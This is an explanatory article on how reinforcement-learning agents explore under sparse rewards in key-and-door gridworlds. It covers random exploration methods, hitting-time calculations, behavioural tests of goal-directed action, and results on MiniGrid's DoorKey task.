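# Sparse-reward exploration by undirected wandering in key-and-door tasks

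## What sparse rewards, wandering and goal-directed behaviour are

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The reward is a number that the designer attaches to events in a task. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere and becomes nonzero only after a long, specific sequence of actions. In a key-and-door task, a common small example, the agent has to fetch a key and open a door before it can reach the only place that gives a reward. Until it gets there, useful and useless actions all receive the same reward of zero. Agents sometimes solve such tasks anyway, by acting at random until an attempt happens to work.

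### A task with one reward

A simple example has two rooms side by side, each four squares by four, separated by a wall with a locked door. The agent starts in the left room, where a key lies in one corner. The goal is a square in the right room. The agent has six actions: step north, south, east or west, pick up, and open. "Pick up" works only on the key's square, and "open" works only next to the door when the agent has the key. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Every other step gives 0, including picking up the key and opening the door. Each attempt, or episode, ends at the goal or after 100 steps, and the next begins from the original layout.

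The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the agent's square, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. Standing in the middle of the left room with the key is therefore a different state from standing there without it. If the agent cannot drop the key or close the door, the task has 65 states, one of which gives a reward. There are 16 states without the key, 16 with the key and the door still locked, and 33 with the door open, counting the doorway as a square.

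A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. It gives a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook, define the agent's objective as the largest expected return, where the return from time t is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the return from the start of the episode is 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83, if the agent reaches the goal on its 20th step, and about 0.37 if it arrives on its 100th. Without discounting, both returns would be 1, and the agent would gain nothing by reaching the goal sooner. Sutton and Barto include a version of this problem as an exercise, in which a maze robot receives an undiscounted reward of 1 for escaping and shows no improvement.

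A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose all the Q-values start at zero. After each step, a common learning rule called Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. In the key task, the reward and the next state's highest Q-value are both zero until the first success, so the update changes nothing and picking up the key keeps the same Q-value as walking into a wall.

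Once the agent succeeds, it has to work out which earlier actions contributed to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) point out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that the reward has to propagate back through the whole sequence of actions before it can strengthen the first one, which is slow when the sequence is long.

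Sutton and Barto write that under sparse reward an agent "may wander aimlessly for long periods of time". Marvin Minsky called this difficulty the plateau problem in 1961. Sutton and Barto also point out that how sparse the reward is depends partly on the agent's policy. An agent that already habitually carried keys to doors would frequently reach the reward in the right-hand room.

The obvious fix is to reward the agent for getting the key as well. This is a form of reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. A known risk is that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces, for example, may learn to take pieces but lose the game. Sutton and Barto therefore advise designers to reward only what they want achieved, which in the key task means returning to a single reward of 1 at the goal.

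### Where the random actions come from

The simplest source of wandering is epsilon-greedy action selection. On most steps the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and on a small fraction ε of steps it picks any action at random. With six actions and ε = 0.1, it chooses the favoured action with probability about 0.917 and each of the others with probability about 0.017. While every Q-value is zero, all the actions tie, and the agent's behaviour depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program breaks them at random, the agent wanders, choosing each action with equal probability. If it always picks the first action on the list, such as moving north, the agent chooses that action on more than nine steps in ten and spends most of its time against the north wall.

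The usual evidence for epsilon-greedy comes from a much easier setting. Sutton and Barto tested it on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten actions each, where every action gave a noisy reward immediately. An agent that never acted at random levelled off at a reward of about 1 per step, against a possible 1.55, and found the best action in only about a third of the problems. An agent with ε = 0.1 usually found the best action. A single random action in those problems produces a usable measurement, but in the key task it does so only if the right further actions happen to follow, and we can calculate how fast that chance shrinks with distance. Epsilon-greedy guarantees that an agent running forever on those simple problems would try every action infinitely often, but Sutton and Barto warn that we can learn little from such guarantees about how well a method works in practice.

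Other agents have no separate random step, because they sample every action from a probability distribution. A softmax policy, for example, makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists it with epsilon-greedy as an undirected method. Many versions first divide the Q-value by a "temperature" τ. At a high temperature the actions are nearly equally likely, and as the temperature falls towards zero the policy becomes greedy. When all Q-values are equal, the softmax is uniform at any temperature, so in the key task it starts out as the same random walk.

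Algorithms that adjust the policy's probabilities directly often add an entropy bonus. The entropy, H = −Σ p log p summed over the actions, measures how spread out the policy's distribution is. It is log 6, about 1.79, for six equally likely actions and 0 for a policy that always takes the same action. The algorithm maximises the return plus a small multiple of this entropy, which keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. The bonus rewards variety among the actions in a state but not reaching new states, so an agent that moves at random around the starting corner for 100 steps still receives the full bonus.

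Robots need a different method because their actions are continuous quantities, such as the voltage on a motor. The usual one is to add a random number to the policy's output at each step. If these numbers are independent, they tend to cancel, and a robot arm trembles in place. Designers who want wider movement use noise that changes gradually, so that a push in one direction lasts for several steps.

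### Undirected and directed exploration

All of these methods are undirected. Thrun (1992) introduced the distinction between undirected and directed exploration in *Efficient Exploration In Reinforcement Learning*, and the field still uses it. According to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), undirected methods use no exploration-specific knowledge. Directed methods use such knowledge. They record which states the agent has visited, how recently it visited them, or how badly it predicted what would happen there, and they choose actions based on what those actions are likely to reveal.

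Undirected exploration need not be uniform. A softmax policy uses Q-values to choose actions, but these estimate reward and carry no information about where the agent has been. *Agent Spaces* (2021) describes undirected exploration as "a sort of serendipity", since the randomness does not aim at any particular state. It also counts Thompson sampling as undirected, which is debatable. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one guess at the values from its current uncertainty and acts as if the guess were true, so it does use a record of what is still uncertain. By Thrun's criterion, it looks more like a directed method that uses randomness.

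Criticism of undirected exploration is nearly as old as the term. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller objected that random actions make an agent "waste plenty of time in already well-explored regions" while other regions stay almost unknown. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to get around an obstacle to a goal by either of two equally good routes, restarting after every crash. The random explorer crashed in 9,993 of 10,000 attempts and ended with a controller that found neither route. Their directed explorer trained a second network to estimate where its model of the world was inaccurate, and steered towards those places. It crashed about 4,000 times in 15,000 attempts and found both routes.

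Knowing where to explore was only part of the directed robot's advantage, since it also had a mechanism for avoiding predicted collisions and 50% more attempts. The robot also received an informative value at every position, which makes the task far easier than one with a single reward. Still, seven arrivals in 10,000 attempts gives a rough idea of what chance achieves, even in one room with one obstacle. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the exploration needed can grow polynomially with the number of states when it is directed, but in general grows exponentially when it is undirected. Thrun and Moller conceded that directed exploration also has limits, since many state spaces are too large to explore exhaustively even once.

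### Two criteria for goal-directed behaviour

An agent that has learned the key task looks purposeful as it walks to the key, then to the door, then to the goal. Animal psychologists saw the same apparent purpose in rats pressing levers for food, and they developed tests that do not depend on how the behaviour looks. An action is goal-directed if it depends both on whether it still produces the outcome and on whether the outcome is still wanted. These criteria go back to work such as Dickinson and Balleine's *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994). Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, call them the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Both are tests of behaviour, despite their mentalistic names, and apply as well to a program as to a rat.

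The test for belief is contingency degradation. Balleine, in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, describes it using two probabilities, that of the outcome given the action and that of the outcome without it. The experimenter gives a rat free food until the two are equal. Pressing the lever then no longer affects how much food the rat gets, so the rat should stop if it was pressing because it believed that pressing produced food.

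Outcome devaluation is the test for desire. In a 1981 experiment by Adams and Dickinson, which Sutton and Barto recount, rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever came back, it no longer delivered pellets, so the injected rats could not learn by trial and error during the test that pressing led to food they now refused. They still pressed less than the others from the start. Since pressing had never made them sick, the widely accepted reading is that they combined what the lever had led to with what the pellets were now worth, though not every psychologist agrees.

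Adams's 1982 follow-up is more useful for thinking about trained programs. Devaluation sharply reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but had little effect on rats that had made 500. Psychologists call the overtrained behaviour a habit, because the situation triggers it regardless of what it now leads to. Watching a rat press the lever would not have shown whether its behaviour was habitual or goal-directed.

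Sutton and Barto connect this to the difference between model-free and model-based algorithms. A model-free agent stores Q-values or a policy and looks up what to do. A model-based agent stores what each action leads to and how much reward each outcome gives, and uses this to work out what to do. If the value of an outcome changes, the model-based agent can change its route without walking it again, while the model-free agent has to relearn step by step.

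Both criteria can be tested on the key task. To test contingency, the experimenter can leave the door open from the start, so that fetching the key no longer contributes anything. An agent whose key-fetching depends on its effect should walk straight through. But none of the 65 states that the agent met in training has the door open and no key in hand. An agent with a table of Q-values has no learned entries for this situation and will act arbitrarily, which looks like neither a habit nor a plan. A neural network will generalise from similar states, and how it does so is the interesting result.

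A related test is to move the key to another corner. An agent that memorised a series of steps will go to the old corner. Going to the new corner is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour, but an agent trained with the key in many places may have learned only to approach whatever looks like a key.

In a devaluation test, the experimenter starts some episodes right beside the goal, with the key in hand and the door open, and lets the agent find that the goal now gives a reward of −1. The experimenter then returns the agent to the usual start, switches learning off, and checks whether it still fetches the key. An agent that learned by one-step updates has corrected its Q-values only near the goal, so it will probably pick up the key, open the door and cross most of the second room before avoiding the goal. A planner with an accurate model would not fetch the key. A policy network that has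 no input for the goal's value cannot pass until further training changes its weights.

Failing the test does not by itself show that an agent's behaviour was a habit, because the agent may not have detected the change or the altered layout may have confused it. Passing one variant is evidence only of the kind of flexibility that the variant required.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

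Descriptions of an agent that finds the key by chance tend to conflate three claims: that the agent has no goal while it wanders, that the policy it learns afterwards is not goal-directed, and that it never forms "get the key" as a subgoal. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and the cases below test each one.

Whether a wandering agent has a goal depends on what "goal" means. In the textbook's sense, the agent has one from the first step, because its learning algorithm is designed to maximise return, even before it receives any reward. By the behavioural criteria, it has none. For an epsilon-greedy agent with every Q-value at zero, deleting the goal square or changing its reward to −1 doesn't alter the probability of any action until the agent first reaches that square.

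Undirected wandering does not determine what an agent learns. In a 1929 experiment by Blodgett, also described by Sutton and Barto, rats explored a maze with no food in it and seemed to learn little. When food appeared, they quickly caught up with rats that had found food there all along. The psychologist Edward Tolman took such results to mean that the rats had been building a map. A program can do something similar, though the parallel is loose because rats probably do not explore the way epsilon-greedy does. The program can record what each action led to during a random walk, then use that record to plan once it finds a reward. Another program could take the identical walk, store only Q-values, and end up with a policy that fails the devaluation test.

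The claim about subgoals is the hardest to check by watching the agent. A subgoal is an intermediate state, such as holding the key, that the agent pursues as a target in its own right. In some agents the designer builds subgoals in as "options", which Aubret and colleagues define by a set of states where the option can start, a policy for carrying it out, and a condition for when it is complete. The subgoal can then be located in the program. A single network trained on the final reward has no such part. Its Q-values for steps towards the key rise because those steps precede the reward, and the resulting walk to the key can look the same as pursuing the key as a subgoal. An observer can distinguish the two only when the key stops being useful, for instance when there are more keys than locks to open.

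## How long chance takes in a corridor with one reward

How long an undirected agent takes to find a reward depends partly on the distance to the reward, but much more on how far a wrong action sets the agent back. A corridor is the simplest example, because we can calculate its hitting time exactly. The hitting time is the expected number of steps before a wandering agent first reaches a given state. The corridor runs n steps from the start to a goal, which gives the only reward. In every square the agent has two actions, each taken with probability one half, and one of them moves it a step forward.

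### What a wrong action costs

Suppose first that the other action moves the agent one step back, or leaves it in place if it is at the start. Let dₖ be the expected number of steps it takes to get from square k to square k + 1. At the start, half of all steps succeed, so d₀ = 2. From a later square the agent takes one step, and half the time this puts it on square k − 1, so it has to get back to k and try again:

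dₖ = 1 + ½(dₖ₋₁ + dₖ), which gives dₖ = dₖ₋₁ + 2

The squares therefore cost 2, 4, 6 steps and so on, and the whole corridor costs n(n + 1).

Now suppose that a wrong action sends the agent all the way back to the start. Researchers call this a combination lock, since one wrong turn means dialling the whole code again. Let Tₖ be the expected number of steps from the start to square k. Half the time, an agent on square k has to pay Tₖ a second time before it can try again:

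dₖ = 1 + ½(Tₖ + dₖ), which gives dₖ = Tₖ + 2

Since Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + dₖ = 2Tₖ + 2, each extra square more than doubles the total, and Tₙ = 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2.

| A wrong action... | Expected steps | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the agent in place | 2n | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| moves it one step back | n(n + 1) | 110 | 420 | 1,640 |
| returns it to the start | 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 | 2,046 | 2,097,150 | about 2.2 trillion |

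The top row shows the effect of distance alone. An agent that never loses ground needs only 40 random steps to get through a 20-step corridor. In the lock, the agent takes another 2,097,110 steps to regain ground it had lost.

We can also count attempts at the lock instead of steps. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) analyses a chain of N states in which a wrong action ends the episode, and finds that a random agent fails 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1 times on average before its first success. For ten steps, that is 1,023 failures. Half of the attempts end after one action, so the average attempt lasts just under two steps, and the 1,024 attempts, including the successful one, add up to the same 2,046 steps.

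Wandering can take exponentially long even when a wrong action sets the agent back only one step. In *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, Koenig (1997) solves the same kind of equations for a corridor he calls quicksand, where two of the three actions in most squares lead one step backwards. The expected time for n states is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 3n − 1, which for a 20-step corridor is about 4.2 million steps, twice as long as the lock. The exponential growth comes from the steady drift away from the goal, and it does not occur when a random walk is as likely to move forwards as backwards.

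### Time limits

Few tasks send the agent back to the start for one wrong action, but most tasks end the episode after a fixed number of steps. An agent that is halfway along the corridor at that point has to start over, so the step limit works as a reset.

The limit's effect depends on how it compares with the hitting time. Suppose each episode in the milder corridor, where a mistake sets the agent back one step, ends after 100 steps. If the corridor is 10 steps long, the agent reaches the goal in about 59% of episodes and the limit makes little difference. At 20 steps, it succeeds in about 8% of episodes, and the expected total to reach the goal rises from 420 steps to about 1,200. At 40 steps, it succeeds in roughly one episode in 11,400, and the expected total rises from 1,640 steps to over a million.

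The two-room key task mixes these cases. A step south undoes a step north, as in the milder corridor. But the agent cannot put the key back or relock the door, so it keeps the key and the door stays unlocked until the time limit ends the episode and the agent loses all its progress.

### Which worlds a random walk can cover

Liu and Brunskill (2018), in *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, asked which worlds are like the milder corridor and which are like the lock. Their agent acts at random for a fixed number of steps while learning Q-values, then acts greedily. They wanted to know when the random phase can be polynomial in length, growing like a fixed power of the number of states and actions rather than doubling with every extra state. Earlier work on Q-learning had reduced this to a question about the covering length, the number of steps needed for an even chance of trying every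 action in every state.

Their bound on the covering length depends on two properties of the walk. One is its stationary distribution φ(s), the share of time the agent would spend in each state if it wandered forever. If the agent keeps wandering after it reaches the goal, it spends 1/11 of its time on each of the 11 squares in the milder 10-step corridor. In the lock, the share halves with each square, and the agent spends only 1/1,024 of its time at the goal.

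The other property is how narrow the worst bottleneck is, which mathematicians measure with the Cheeger constant. Divide the states into two groups, and ask on what fraction of the steps it takes in the smaller group the agent crosses into the other. The Cheeger constant is the lowest such fraction over all possible divisions. Take the two rooms of the key task with the door already open, and an agent that can only move. Just one of the left room's 16 squares borders the doorway, and one of the four moves from there leads through it, so the agent leaves the room on one step in 64. For S states and A actions, the covering length is at most

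8A ln(4SA) × [2 ln(2/φₘᵢₙ) / ln(2/(2 − λ)) + 1] × Σ 1/φ(s)

where φₘᵢₙ is the smallest share of time for any state, and λ is a number computed from the walk that approaches zero only when the bottleneck becomes very narrow. If neither φₘᵢₙ nor λ is exponentially small, random exploration takes polynomial time.

Checking these quantities for every world would be tedious, so Liu and Brunskill give a condition that is easier to recognise. A world has locally symmetric actions if every action that leads from one state to another has a matching action that leads back with the same probability. The random walk is then equivalent to a walk on a network whose links all run both ways, where no state gets an exponentially small share of the time. Most gridworlds meet this condition, including ones with several rooms.

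The bound separates feasible worlds from infeasible ones, but it is too loose to predict how long a walk will take. For the 33 squares of the two open rooms, the bound is more than 100 million steps, while a standard argument about walks on networks shows that the expected time to visit every square is less than 4,300 steps.

The combination lock has no symmetry of this kind, because a single action undoes many. An agent that knows the code can cross the lock in n steps, so no state is far from any other, and some directed methods have guarantees that rely on this. A random walk still needs exponentially many steps, so the distance between states is the wrong measure of how long wandering takes. Liu and Brunskill call such worlds "trapdoor" domains and include Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which death returns the explorer to an earlier point. In Pong, where epsilon-greedy agents do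 well, play also restarts after each point, but from positions spread more evenly over the game. Their analysis of Pong ignores the ball's speed and the edges of the field, so it is better read as a plausible explanation than as a proof.

The key task also fails the symmetry condition, because no action puts the key back. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and here the asymmetry helps because a one-way step towards the goal shortens the walk.

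### A trail of small rewards

Liu and Brunskill's conditions concern only how the agent moves. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, also consider the rewards. They compare three gridworlds with the same layout, moves and best route. Each episode lasts H = 13 steps, just long enough to reach the goal without a detour. In the first world, only the goal gives a reward. In the second, there are also small rewards of 1/(2H) every B steps along the route. In the third, the small rewards lead away from the goal into a corner.

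Their analysis asks how easily an agent can discover that its current policy is not the best. An epsilon-greedy agent with A actions takes any particular action that it does not currently favour with probability ε/A. If it has to take a whole series of such actions before it sees any improvement, these probabilities multiply. Dann and colleagues express this as a "myopic exploration gap" α, and the number of episodes needed grows with 1/α². With a reward only at the goal, some poor policies have a gap of

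α = ½(ε/A)^(H/2)

while with helpful breadcrumbs every poor policy has a gap of at least

α ≥ (1/2H)(ε/A)^(B/2)

The exponent now contains the distance to the next breadcrumb instead of the distance to the goal. For four actions, ε = 0.1 and a breadcrumb every three steps, 1/α² falls from about 3 × 10²¹ to at most 43 million. Both numbers are factors in a worst-case bound, so comparing them is more informative than looking at either alone.

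The calculation also shows that epsilon-greedy can be worse than pure chance. A uniformly random agent takes the 13 right actions in a row about once in 67 million episodes. An epsilon-greedy agent that has settled on the wrong action in every square has a 2.5% chance of taking the right one at each step, so it completes the sequence about once in 7 × 10²⁰ episodes. Liu and Brunskill note the same problem in the combination lock, where the favoured action can keep undoing progress from random steps. The effective horizon, another measure of difficulty, is how far ahead an agent has to search if it acts at random after that point.

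In the world with misleading breadcrumbs, the agent quickly learns to follow the trail into the corner. Once it collects every breadcrumb, its gap is as small as it would be without them, and finding the goal still takes exponentially many episodes. Frequent rewards help only if each one leaves the agent closer to the next improvement.

Designers often use potential-based reward shaping, which assigns each state a "potential" and gives the agent an extra reward based on the change in potential at each step. These extra rewards cancel out over a whole episode, so every policy keeps its original return. Dann and colleagues show that in small worlds shaping also leaves the exploration gap unchanged, even though it often speeds up learning in practice. They attribute the practical benefit to the agent's initial Q-values, which can be too high or too low under shaping. Earlier work had already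 found that these initial values can make the difference between exponential and polynomial time.

### A penalty that keeps the agent moving

In 1991 Steven Whitehead proved that Q-learning can take exponentially long to reach a goal for the first time. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, replied that the problem came from how researchers had set up the task, and that a small change to the rewards or the initial values would fix it.

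Koenig explains in his thesis that Q-values that start at zero stay there until the first success, so the agent walks at random and keeps no record of which actions it has tried. Replaying stored steps to the learning algorithm, a common way to speed up learning, doesn't help before that success because the replayed updates don't change the Q-values either.

Now give the agent a reward of −1 for every step and nothing for reaching the goal. With no discounting and a learning rate of 1, the update becomes

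Q(s, a) ← −1 + (highest Q-value in the next state)

and the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the combination lock, suppose it begins with the wrong action. That action's Q-value drops to −1, so the agent prefers the forward action, which is still at 0. On the next square it tries the wrong action again and returns to the start, where the best Q-value is by now −1. The wrong action therefore gets −2. The next time the agent reaches that square, it goes forward.

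We can see why this stays fast by taking the sum of all the Q-values minus the best one in the agent's current square. Each step lowers this total by one, except for a few steps at the start, where the wrong action leaves the agent in place. An action's Q-value can never fall below minus the true number of steps to the goal when starting with that action, so the total has a lower limit, and the agent must reach the goal before the total would pass it. In a 20-step lock, the agent arrives within 650 steps however it breaks ties, while the random walk needs 2,097,150 on average.

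Koenig shows that for deterministic worlds, the worst case grows as the number of state-action pairs times the greatest distance to the goal. If no two actions in a state lead to the same place, this is at most of order n³ for n states. The key task has 65 states and six actions, and the goal is never much more than 20 steps away, so the product is around 8,000.

A designer who wants to keep the single reward of 1 at the goal can get the same effect by starting every Q-value at 1 and discounting. With γ = 0.99, the Q-value of an action that leads to another ordinary state drops to 0.99 the first time the agent tries it, so untried actions have higher values. Koenig proves that this agent behaves exactly like one that receives a penalty for each step. Both agents start with Q-values that are too high and lower them as they try actions.

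Koenig gives a counterexample showing that a record of past actions is not always enough to beat a random walk. Edge Counting always takes the action the agent has tried least often in its current state, a rule that Claude Shannon used in the 1940s for a mechanical mouse in a maze. In a version of the lock whose first state has only one action, Edge Counting can take 3·2ⁿ⁻² − 2 steps for n states, which is exactly the random walk's average. The counts make the agent reset about as often as it advances, as random choice does. Q-values with a penalty do better because they also carry information back from the states an action leads to.

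This makes it harder to classify an algorithm as directed or undirected. The Q-learning agent is always greedy and has no exploration component. With a reward only at the goal, it wanders without using any record of its visits, but with a penalty, the same program's Q-values carry a trace of those visits and guide its actions, which makes its exploration directed. Count-based bonuses achieve something similar by explicitly rewarding rarely visited states.

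These guarantees hold only if the goal remains reachable from every state, each action always has the same result, and the agent keeps a separate Q-value for every state and action. Koenig points out that if actions have random results, a run of bad luck can push a good action's Q-value below its true value, and a greedy agent may then never try it again. In some worlds with random results, even the best possible policy needs exponentially many steps. If an episode can end in failure, an agent penalized for every step may also learn to fail quickly.

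### What a map adds

The penalised agent remembers the values of its actions but has no map, so it can't work out a route to a distant square and often crosses familiar ground by a roundabout path. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons measured how many steps a map would save. Their mapping agent tries new actions in the same order as the Q-learning agent but always takes the shortest known path to the next one, so it never needs more steps than the Q-learning agent. In one world built to show the difference, Q-learning can need order n³ steps, while the mapping agent needs only order n². With 101 states, their formulas give 62,475 steps for Q-learning in a bad case and at most 3,974 with the map.

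In other worlds, a map doesn't help with the worst case. Koenig and Simmons describe one in which each state has a single action that leads forward and others that lead back to each of the earlier states. The agent can't tell these actions apart until it tries them, and with bad luck it tries the forward one last. Any method that starts without knowing what the actions do can then need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 171,700 for 101 states, whether it plans or not. A map shortens trips between known places, but it doesn't show what untried actions do. In the key task, a mapping agent could walk straight back to the locked door, but it would have no reason to expect the key to open it.

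An agent can beat this limit only if it knows something in advance. Koenig and Simmons (1996) show in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that prior knowledge of how the states connect reduces the number of steps further.

### Repeating a random action

Knowledge can also be as simple as a guess about how actions behave. Epsilon-greedy agents seldom get far from their usual path because they choose each random action independently, so the actions tend to cancel out. The only change in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) is that an exploring agent picks a random action and a random duration, then repeats the action for that many steps.

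Each burst repeats one random action for a number of steps drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of n steps is proportional to 1/n². About 61% of bursts last a single step, as in ordinary epsilon-greedy, but around 3% last 20 steps or more. Some biologists describe foraging animals similarly, with many short moves and a few very long ones. In a 20-step combination lock where the forward action is the same in every square, about one burst in 64 goes in the right direction for long enough to reach the goal from any square. An agent that chooses each action separately needs about a million attempts.

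Dabney and colleagues tested the method on four small tasks with sparse rewards, including a version of the lock called DeepSea and an open 23-by-23 grid. They placed the goal in the grid away from the walls, and in a different row and column from the start, so that a single straight run would not find it. The method learned considerably faster than epsilon-greedy on all four tasks.

They then added the method to two agents that play 57 Atari games, scoring each game so that random play gets 0 and a human gets 1. For the stronger agent, R2D2, the median score rose from 16.44 to 17.77. The average shortfall from the human score, counted as zero in games where the agent matched or beat the human, fell from 0.102 to 0.077. A version of R2D2 with novelty rewards had a lower median, 11.14, and a larger shortfall, 0.151, though its mean score was the highest. Novelty rewards often did better on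 the games where exploration is hardest, but they greatly lowered the agent's scores on the others. The R2D2 results average only three runs, so the small gain in the median is weaker evidence than the results on the small tasks.

The method relies on an action having much the same effect in every state. When Dabney and colleagues shuffled the effects of actions in every state of DeepSea, its advantage over epsilon-greedy disappeared. Ordinary epsilon-greedy can also benefit from consistent actions if it uses a neural network. In the chain used by Moerland and colleagues, it solved the task when the right action was always the same, but learned nothing when the right action varied from state to state. They attribute this to generalisation, since a network that comes to favour an action in one state tends to favour it in others.

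Dabney and colleagues also expect trouble in mazes that turn every few steps, in grids with many hazards that end the episode, and wherever the agent can spend thousands of steps walking into a wall. The key task has some of these problems. Two of its six actions are "pick up" and "open", so a third of the bursts would leave the agent standing still. A long burst of movement might get the agent across a room, but the agent also has to stop on the key's square and switch to "pick up".

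The method is still undirected by the definition used here. During a burst, the agent remembers which action it is repeating and for how many more steps, but it keeps no record of where it has been or what it is uncertain about. It is as likely to set off towards a corner it has visited a thousand times as towards one it has never seen. It is faster than epsilon-greedy because it keeps going in the same direction, which its designers assumed would lead somewhere new.

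## How a wandering agent finds the key in DoorKey, and what it learns

The two-room key task is a simplified version of DoorKey, a common test of exploration under sparse rewards. DoorKey is part of MiniGrid, a package of small gridworlds by Maxime Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues. Random actions solve its smallest version fairly often and its largest version almost never, so it is useful for studying when random exploration stops being enough.

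### The task

DoorKey usually comes in grids of 5×5, 6×6, 8×8 and 16×16 squares. These sizes include the outer wall, so an 8×8 grid has a 6×6 interior. A dividing wall with one locked door splits the interior into two rooms. The positions of the dividing wall, door, agent and key are random, but the agent and key always start in the left room. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, write these rules as equations, with the goal fixed in the bottom right corner. In the 5×5 grid, each room is only one square wide and three high.

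The agent faces one of four directions and has seven actions, which *StructRL* (2026) lists as turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle and done. Picking up, dropping and toggling all act on the square directly ahead. Toggling a locked door opens it if the agent has the key, and toggling an unlocked door opens or closes it. The agent can drop the key only onto an empty square. "Done" has no effect in this task. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses a variant in which the agent picks up the key by walking onto it, so a wandering agent doesn't also have to choose the pick-up action by chance.

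The agent normally sees an area of seven by seven squares and stands in the middle of the bottom row. Three numbers describe each square, giving the type of object, its colour and its state, such as whether a door is open, closed or locked. *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) includes an example in which the key lies straight ahead, a wall runs along the agent's left, and the squares beyond the walls are marked as unseen. The agent's own square shows what it is carrying. Some researchers show the agent the whole grid instead, so it doesn't have to search for the door.

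MiniGrid also supplies a written instruction, "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", which *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) quotes. Agents that learn purely by trial and error usually don't receive it. *Deep Intrinsic Surprise-Regularized Control (DISRC)* (2026), for example, discards the text and trains on the agent's view alone.

If the agent reaches the goal at step t, it receives

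1 − 0.9t/T

where T is the time limit. Otherwise it receives nothing, and there is no reward for the key or the door. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, use the official limits of 250 steps for the 5×5 grid and 640 for the 8×8 grid. That is ten steps for every square of the grid, and the same rule gives 2,560 steps for the 16×16 grid. Success on the very last step still pays 0.1.

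### A lucky episode, and how to waste one

In one possible 5×5 layout, the agent starts in the top square of the left room, facing down. The key is in the bottom square, and the door is next to the middle square. An agent that chooses every action at random might move forward, pick up the key, turn left to face the door, toggle it open and move forward twice into the other room. If it then turns right and moves forward again, it reaches the goal after eight actions and receives a reward of about 0.97.

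The chance of taking those eight actions in that order is one in 7⁸, or about one in 5.8 million. The agent's real chances are much better, because it has 250 steps and most mistakes only waste steps. It can turn in circles, walk into walls and try to pick up things that are not there, and still reach the goal.

A random agent can also drop the key soon after picking it up. The square ahead is empty at that point, because that is where the key was, so a random action has a one in seven chance of putting the key back. If the square ahead were always empty, the agent would drop the key after seven actions on average, and would keep it for 20 actions less than one time in 20. Walls make drops less likely, since the agent cannot drop the key while facing one.

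In DoorKey, only unlocking the door is permanent, a detail the simplified two-room task left out. Toggling the door again closes it without locking it, so the agent no longer needs the key. The agent can't walk over a dropped key, so in a room one square wide, dropping the key in its path blocks the route until the agent picks it up again.

### The arithmetic of three stages

An agent that needs several lucky events in one episode is rarely rewarded. Suppose it gets the key in one episode in 20, opens the door in one in 20 of those, and reaches the goal in one in 20 of those. It then receives a reward once in 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 episodes. If the designer instead rewards each stage, and the agent masters a stage as soon as it has received that reward once, it needs about 20 episodes for each of the three stages, or 60 in total. For n stages that each have probability p, the agent needs about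 1/pⁿ episodes if only the goal is rewarded and n/p if every stage is.

This is an idealisation, because real agents do not master a stage after one reward and the stages are not equally hard. Shi and colleagues measured how far agents got in the 8×8 grid after about 2.1 million training steps. They trained the agents with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular algorithm that adjusts the policy's probabilities in small steps. One group of agents picked up the key in 32% of episodes, opened the door in 2.0% and reached the goal in about 0.3%. Their chances of passing each stage once they had reached it were therefore roughly one in three, one in 16 and one in six. These agents had some training, so the figures do not measure pure chance, but they suggest that the door is the hardest stage. To open it, the agent must stand on one particular square, face the right way, still have the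 key, and choose "toggle".

Rewarding the stages does not guarantee quick learning either. St-Arnaud and colleagues give 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. They also add 0.01 for every step towards the next target and subtract 0.01 for every step away from it. After 1,000 learning steps in an 8×8 grid, DQN, the standard neural-network version of Q-learning, had an average score of 0.0. A version that chose its actions with a softmax averaged 0.74, not much more than the 0.6 given for the key and door together. A thousand steps is very little training, so these scores are better evidence of how far the figure of 60 is from practice than of how useful stage rewards are.

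A designer who rewards the agent for picking up the key should do so only once per episode. Otherwise the agent may learn to drop the key and pick it up again repeatedly. Researchers have also had language models write the stage rewards, as in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026).

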